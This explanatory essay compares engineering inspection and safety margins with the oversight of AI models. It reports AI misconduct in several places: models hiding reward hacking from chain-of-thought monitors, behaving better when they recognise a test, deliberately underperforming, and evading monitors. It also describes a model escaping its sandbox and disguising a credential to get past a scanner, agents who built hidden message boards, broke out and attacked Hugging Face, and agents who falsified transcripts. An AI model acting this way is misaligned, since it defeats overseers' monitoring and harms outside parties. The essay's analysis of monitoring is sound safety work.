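The 1 percent figure depends on all cracks being equally easy to find. Suppose 5 percent of cracks lie under a bracket where no inspector can see them, and inspectors find about 95 percent of the others at each inspection. The average chance of detection is still 90 percent, but two inspections now miss 5.3 percent of cracks, and further inspections cannot bring that below 5 percent.

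The interval also depends on the growth rate. If the stress range is twice what the engineer assumed, the crack grows eight times as fast and passes from 5 to 25 mm in 35,000 cycles. With inspections every 140,000 cycles, the chance that one falls in that period is only one in four, and about 77 percent of such cracks go unnoticed.

### The Silver Bridge and Aloha Airlines flight 243

The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. On 15 December 1967 it collapsed in rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people. Its deck hung from chains of long steel bars with an eye at each end, and pins through the eyes joined one link to the next. Over 39 years, a crack inside one of these eyes had grown to a depth of about 2.5 mm, which was enough to break the bar. Each link had only two bars, so the chain came apart and the whole bridge fell within about a minute.

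The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that inspectors could not have found the crack without taking the joint apart. On a bridge in service, that would have meant supporting the chain some other way. More frequent inspections would not have helped. More bars in each link might have helped, since the others could have held the load until someone noticed the broken one. Congress responded by ordering national standards for bridge inspection. Inspections under those standards have surely found many other defects, but they would not have exposed this crack.

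On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flown by Aloha Airlines lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and the pilots landed the aircraft with the other 94 people on board. The aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, and cabin pressure had stretched its skin a little on each one. Fatigue cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes along a joint where the glue had failed.

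Inspectors could have detected these cracks, and the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing them. Inspectors had to check row after row of rivets, often at night, and the work was tedious. One passenger told investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but had told no one.

The designers had also planned for something like a leak. They expected strips of reinforcement to stop any tear and turn it into a small flap, which would release the cabin pressure safely. But the small cracks joined along the row of rivets, and the tear ran past the strips.

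Better lighting, training and working hours could have prevented the Aloha accident, but they would not have prevented the Silver Bridge collapse, where a warning sign existed but nobody could have seen it. After any failure, it is therefore worth establishing whether there was no sign, a sign nobody could have seen, or a sign that people missed.

### Evident and hidden failures

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* distinguishes between evident and hidden failures. The December 2025 essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and its author previously assessed equipment risks at ExxonMobil. Operators notice an evident failure during normal work, as a driver soon notices a flat tyre, and can usually repair it unless the failure itself is catastrophic. Hidden failures typically affect equipment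 needed only in an emergency, such as a spare tyre. A fuel valve, for instance, may be stuck open for months without anyone knowing until a furnace malfunctions and the operators try to close it.

Engineers test standby equipment on a schedule to find hidden failures. If a valve fails on average once every ten years, and someone tests it once a year and repairs it if it has failed, it is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 percent.

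A program that monitors a language model for misbehaviour is also standby equipment. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, and neither does a working one when the model behaves well. The developer can tell the two cases apart only by giving the monitor examples that should set it off.

The MIRI essay argues that training can turn an evident failure of a model into a hidden one. Developers sometimes use a "honeypot", a simulated situation in which the model has an opportunity to deceive them. If the model does so, they have found a failure. They might then train the model until it passes, but this training rewards any change that produces a pass, including getting better at recognising the test or deceiving without being caught.

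The essay contains no measurements, but OpenAI researchers had found a case of this earlier in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. A second model read its written reasoning and penalised any sign that it intended to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but the second model could no longer detect the cheating from its written reasoning.

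A developer can still reasonably train a model after it fails a test, as a mechanic would repair a cracked part. But passing the same test afterwards doesn't show whether the training fixed the fault or only hid it, just as a crack disappears from view whether the part is repaired or painted over. To find out which happened, the developer needs a second test that played no part in the training. Even that might not catch a model that pursued its own aims and deliberately hid its failures.

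### What can be inspected in a model

Behavioural tests are the most common form of inspection. A pass-or-fail result gives little warning, but a test that estimates elicitation probabilities may show that a refusal is weakening before it fails.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text and flag a forbidden plan before the model acts on it. Of all the methods, this comes closest to hearing a beam creak before it breaks, but it works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that leads to its actions.

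To build a probe for dishonesty, a researcher records the numbers inside a model while it produces honest and dishonest answers, then fits a simple formula that separates the two groups. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this for one of Meta's Llama models in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers in their tests, with the threshold set so that 1 percent of ordinary answers raised a false alarm.

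Those rates are better than the 90 percent in the crack example, but most alarms are still false when deception is rare. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. The researchers considered the method promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

Engineers measure how often aircraft inspectors miss cracks by having them inspect panels with cracks of known size. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did something similar for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but unlike the others, it could only prompt the model and could not examine its weights or training data. Four teams and one planted fault are far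 too few to establish a detection rate, but a larger experiment of this kind could.

Incident reports are the last source. They are written after something has gone wrong, so they are useful mainly as warnings about the next failure, which may be larger.

### When inspection changes the result

A test can change how a language model behaves, because the test is part of the model's input, whereas an ultrasonic scan does not change the crack it measures.

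In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. People would do so 92 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

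Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that it does. The training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert forbidden actions from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they took covert actions less often when they were more aware of this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

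Clean tests are weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the model recognises 80 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 count as evidence, and the bound rises to 5 percent.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems especially prone to this. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, the model is remarkably aware of being evaluated. Gizmodo quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, that telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. When that happens, the monitor has less evidence to collect.

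OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The news site Forkast reports that a monitor reading only the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases when the model was told to evade it. At a detection rate of 11 percent, about 40 independent inspections would be needed to reduce the chance of missing a case to 1 percent. Inspections of the same model's reasoning are unlikely to be independent, so even 40 might not be enough.

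Most of these results come from tests in which people asked the model to hide something. They show what Astra can do but don't establish that it hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model conceals messages in innocent-looking text.

Weaker monitoring might, however, explain part of why Astra received only about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in OpenAI's simulation. The number of flags is the number of failures multiplied by the share that the monitor detects. If that share fell from 90 to 45 percent, the flags would halve even if the model behaved no better. Nothing suggests so large a fall in ordinary tasks, and the detection rate should fall less for a monitor that has access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But comparing two models by their flags is reliable only if someone has measured the monitor's detection rate on both. Tomek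 Korbak of OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted by The Stack, that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

### Small failures in a long-running model

AI models sometimes fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules asked participants to submit results to GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub.

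In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither kind of behaviour. The company noticed because it had given the model to only a few people and was watching how they used it. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can interrupt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.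 It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

This counts against the strongest reading of MIRI's argument, since OpenAI says that improvement on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. But the record covers only a few weeks of limited use, and the company's own monitors supplied much of the evidence.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

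On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. The attackers were AI agents (models that can run programs and use other tools) that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit.

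In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes the weeks before the attack as follows. The agents could download software packages from a service called Artifactory.

- 8 May: An agent in training could not reach files it needed for a task. It tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory and failed.
- 12 and 13 May: Agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and these grew into a message board.
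- 26 May: By this date, agents had used a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. At around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- 26 and 27 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights in Artifactory. The next day, a security alert led staff to the run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
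- 4 and 5 July: The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. Staff found that someone had taken control of it as an administrator, shut it down, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. On 8 July, agents built a new message board by hiding messages in the names of folders, and again reached the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after OpenAI staff had first noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, and two weeks after the decision not to stop the run. The warning signs could be detected, unlike those at the Silver Bridge, and staff saw several of them, which did not happen at Aloha. They treated the problem as a fault in Artifactory and fixed that fault, but the agents still tended to look for a way out. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting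 incidents did not know about the message board or see the significance of the communication between agents.

OpenAI probably had another warning. It restored access to its long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it must have learned of that model's escape from a sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI found other signs only after the attack, when it reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had become more frequent over time. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about equally common but had become more serious. Had someone plotted these trends during training, they would have looked much like a growing crack. The agents also reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, so a monitor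 that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to find.

Axios reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. No one has independently confirmed OpenAI's account of May, because the outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and the earlier training incidents were outside their scope.

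The records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts to make it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different attempts.

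Connecting the attack with OpenAI ultimately required outside information. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. They learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### A release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI turned the attack into a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, so a perfect score on a test built from one incident does not show that the tendency has gone.

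On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not name these evaluations.

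Here the inspection worked much as it should for an aircraft. Tests revealed a decline from one version to the next, and OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor by then, which suggests that behavioural tests can still give warning when reading the reasoning becomes less reliable. It is unknown how many other faults the same tests would have missed, because finding one fault does not show how many remain.

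The decision also had a drawback, because the company's own results showed that the new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, as Jain pointed out in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Customers want that persistence, but in the Hugging Face evaluations, OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer on a task were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

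## What can be used where no safety factor can be calculated

GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly shelved because of poor results in safety tests. The reported reasons did not include a probability of failure or a ratio of capacity to load. Other fields routinely make decisions like this. Toxicologists set limits for chemicals without a model of how much a human body can withstand, and safety engineers have many methods that don't require a measured strength.

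### Dividing a harmless dose by 100

For food additives, toxicologists take the highest dose that causes test animals no observed harm and divide it by a safety factor of 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake. *Metabolism, variability and risk assessment* (Dorne, 2010) describes this as the level that people can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. If the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

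According to *Safety Factors*, toxicologists now often explain the factor of 100 as two factors of 10, one for the difference between animals and humans and one for differences among humans. Regulators may use 1,000 or 5,000 for substances they believe have severe effects. Clausen and Cantwell list further factors for studies that were too short or left out some kinds of harm, so toxicology has its own version of partial factors.

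Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever discussed their safety factors with each other. Yet both have to separate natural variation from ignorance and worry about the tails of probability distributions. They also face countervailing risks, where a precaution against one danger increases another. For example, a very strict limit on a preservative could lead to more spoiled food.

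A toxicologist who follows the rule can also call a dose safe when the data don't show whether it is. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, a study puts the highest harmless dose for rats between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, with 4 as the observed value. Humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, so the highest harmless dose for humans could be from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. Dividing 4 by 10, the usual factor for going from animals to humans, gives 0.4 milligrams, which may be more than humans can take without harm.

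The size of the margin also depends partly on convention. Schenk (2011) compared 88 recommended EU workplace limits with limits derived by the default method for the EU's chemicals law. The default method gave margins about six times as large on average, but the ratio ranged from 0.3 to 58.

The rule also still depends on the ordering property. Clausen and Cantwell mention a debate about substances that cause more of a certain harm at a low dose than at a higher one.

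Suppose a developer applied the rule to a language model. Testers send one fixed prompt 10,000 times without getting a harmful answer, and the provider limits each user to 100 tries. The elicitation probability is then at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence, so a user's chance of success is at most about 3 percent. This bound is useful, but it applies only to that prompt. Toxicologists can adjust their factor of 10 by comparing rats with humans across many chemicals, but nobody has a comparable record for testers' and attackers' prompts. Some published defences went from near-perfect results to failure under adaptive attack, which suggests that no fixed factor would cover the difference.

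### Four kinds of safety measure

Safety factors are one tool among many. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories. They argue that the principles make more sense when we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Doorn and Hansson base their case for keeping safety factors on the same distinction.

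Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for a counterpart to each category. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error. Varshney argues that this is enough for some uses, but not when safety matters. For example, a program that recommends drug doses could be right 99.9 percent of the time but make all its mistakes on small children.

| Category | Engineering example | Varshney's counterpart | Needs a measured capacity? |
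|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Fireproof materials | Models that people can interpret and that rely on real causes | No |
| Safety reserves | A rod twice as strong as necessary | Training goals that go beyond average accuracy | Yes, to know the size of the reserve |
| Safe failure | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | Passing difficult or rare cases to a person | No, but something must detect the failure |
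| Procedural safeguards | Training and maintenance | Software designed to help people use it safely | No |

The first category is hard to apply to a language model with billions of weights. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) rules out explaining a complex model's decisions afterwards as a shortcut, because the explanation is not the rule the model used. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) considered inherently safe AI far off and concentrated on the other categories. It defined a safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance on the road. This difference is useful to measure, but it is a shortfall that developers want to reduce, whereas a rod's margin is surplus strength.

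Inherent safety is easier to achieve in the system around the model. Hansson distinguishes between excluding a hazard, as when a factory replaces a dangerous substance, and merely enclosing it, as when the factory seals the substance in. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had only enclosed the hazard, since its agents could still reach Artifactory. Running the agents on a computer with no network connection would have excluded it, but they could not then have downloaded software during a task.

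Safe failure can be used without knowing a model's capacity, but it depends on reliably detecting when the model is failing. If a model hands over to a person whenever its confidence is low, the safeguard fails when the model's output is wrong but its confidence is high.

### Margins on what a model is able to do

A developer can also apply the margin to a model's abilities, by taking precautions before the model can cause serious harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which the company has since rewritten, was an early example. It measured progress in effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning level so that a model would need about six times as much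 effective compute to reach the dangerous capability.

Suppose the danger lies at six times the effective compute of the warning level, and a model falls just short of that level in one test. If its effective compute has quadrupled by the next test, it is still a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 short of the danger. This is a true safety factor because the load grows in a known way towards a limit, although the position of that limit is an estimate. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework also relied on early-warning tests, with the aim of running them at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

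In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out.

Capabilities are easier to measure on a scale than dispositions. A model that cannot carry out a step of an attack cannot complete any attack that requires that step. An attacker can reword a request until the model stops refusing, but rewording alone is much less likely to supply knowledge that the model lacks. Testers can also give the model as much help as they can, such as extra training, better tools and many attempts, and see how far it gets. If it still fails by a wide margin, that is fairly good evidence that it would also fail with less help.

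A margin measured on this scale can still overstate safety. Better tools or fine-tuning can add abilities after the test. If they are worth a doubling of effective compute, the model in the example goes from a factor of 1.5 below the danger level to a third above it. Capabilities can also appear abruptly, and Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with scale or prompting. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, and testers look only for capabilities that someone has thought of.

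A buffer of this kind also doesn't cover harm that requires no special ability. An agent with the right password can delete a company's records even if it can't help build a weapon. Once a model has passed the dangerous level, no buffer remains, and the model's safety depends on its disposition and the barriers around it.

### Layers that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one layer of protection. A filter may screen the request, the model may refuse it, and a monitor may stop a harmful answer. If each layer fails in one of 100 attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail in one in a million attacks.

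Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that makes every layer fail at once, such as a disguised request that no layer detects. That cause occurs in 1 attack in 1,000, so adding layers cannot bring the risk below that.

| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
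| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Here, adding the third layer or making each layer's separate failures ten times rarer barely reduces the risk, but halving the probability of the shared cause halves it.

Engineers look for layers of protection that work in different ways, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat them all. Hansson's example is the Swedish plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Something that corrodes the copper probably won't also move the rock. Layers of AI protection often have more in common, especially if they are all language models.

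Hansson also defends layers that seem unnecessary according to a probability calculation. He imagines a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and whose analysts find that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats because they don't depend on the hull staying intact, but it is weaker for a second filter that tends to miss what the first one misses.

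Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which methods of making AI safe are likely to fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
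- Something produces emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

The counts below come from Dung and Mai's summary table.

| Method | How it works | Conditions under which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
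| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

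The first three methods fit easily into current training, but all three fail under five of the seven conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have little incentive to adopt it.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two should still work under every condition except dangerous generalisation. This is partly too generous, since adding a method that needs few resources doesn't reduce the resources the other one needs. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

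Their ratings are judgments, not measurements, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. The text and the table are inconsistent in places. For instance, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Knowing that two methods share a weakness is also not enough to determine how often they fail together, and the layered calculation requires that number.

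For filters and monitors, a developer could measure how often the safeguards fail on the same attack. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test attacks get past the filter and 10 get past the model's refusals. If the failures were independent, we would expect 0.1 attacks to get past both. If 5 do, the two layers stop barely more than either one alone. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the test, since a determined attacker looks for requests that get past every layer.

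### Borrowing from nuclear safety

The usual calculation of risk multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by its consequences and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this impractical for systems built on language models, because attackers adapt and nobody can list all the possible accidents. They recommend choosing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies used in nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields when probabilities are unavailable.

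Some of these are already familiar in software, such as releasing a product in stages, but others are less so, such as having engineers systematically list every way each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Gutfraind and Bier also suggest using several kinds of filter, having the system hand over to a person when something unusual happens, and building a safety culture in which staff question hazardous practices. OpenAI staff could have used such a culture in June 2026, when they saw the agents' message board and let the run continue.

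There is little evidence that the catalogue helps. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by a language model, reviewers judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The project team had already considered or used another 31 percent. The list can therefore prompt ideas, but these figures don't measure whether the ideas reduced errors, and the project did not deal with attackers. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic methods may be more cost-effective once enough data exist.

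### Whether high reliability needs a theory

Engineering at its best is extremely reliable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the risk of dying on a commercial jet flight in 2022 at 0.11 in a million. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers could reach similar reliability by adopting other engineers' practices, starting with a detailed specification of what a system should do and what errors are acceptable.

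Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm that built equipment for missile guidance and for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. His colleagues could not test their instrument there, yet it worked the first time. He says this was because they knew exactly what the instrument had to do and in what conditions, and had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They tested mainly to compare measurements with those predictions. A mismatch could reveal something the models had left out, even if the instrument passed.

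Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company on its own. He argues that nobody can write a specification for such an AI, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. It would also have to behave well the first time it could seize power irreversibly, and no safe test can reproduce that situation. He concludes that developers need a theory of the AI's motivation good enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they can't test, and that they are nowhere near having one.

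One objection is that a specification only has to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI would find loopholes in any such list, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the list, they would hardly need the list. That answer seems too dismissive. One reader of the essay points to industrial safety methods that specify a system's dangerous states and keep it out of them, without specifying everything else. A rule that no agent may hold both a customer's password and an internet connection is easy to check, whatever the agent's motives.

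Another reader argues that developers could set narrower targets, such as a 99.99 percent success rate against certain kinds of attack in a single use of a model. The reader points out that carmakers make vehicles much safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track, where it may be 99.99 percent reliable but still be useless at high speed in cold rain. He grants that language models can be reliable in this sense, but says they are not robust, because they sometimes go badly wrong in unusual situations.

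Both are right about different uses. A narrow target is useful if the provider can keep the model within the conditions the target covers, for instance by restricting its tools and the length of its tasks. Even then, 99.99 percent per step is modest for an agent on a long task, because the risk builds up with every step. A reader with experience of large computer systems adds that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further improvement is far more expensive than the last and also requires the developer to give up features.

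Narrow reliability doesn't answer Byrnes's argument when an AI has to act in conditions nobody has tested. Something has to connect the tests to the new conditions, as mechanics does for Köhler's rod. But Byrnes doubts that language models will become AGI of this kind, so his argument is less pressing for a coding assistant in a restricted environment than for a company that runs itself.

### What a safety case can claim in the meantime

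Without such a theory, a developer can still make claims narrow enough to support. The most robust are that the model is unable to cause a particular harm or that outside barriers would prevent it, because these claims don't assume the model will behave well.

Lee and colleagues also describe comparative claims, for example that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it would replace. They illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. Such a comparison does not require an absolute probability of failure, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the existing systems used as the baseline never received formal certification. An average can also hide the fact that ten copies of a model share the same mistakes, whereas ten human evaluators make different ones.

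Claims about a disposition have to be narrower. A developer might write that one version of a model, without internet access, complied with none of 3,000 harmful requests drawn from last month's traffic. This result supports a bound on the failure rate for similar requests, but only until the weights, tools or traffic change. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that a change in the system triggers a new review.
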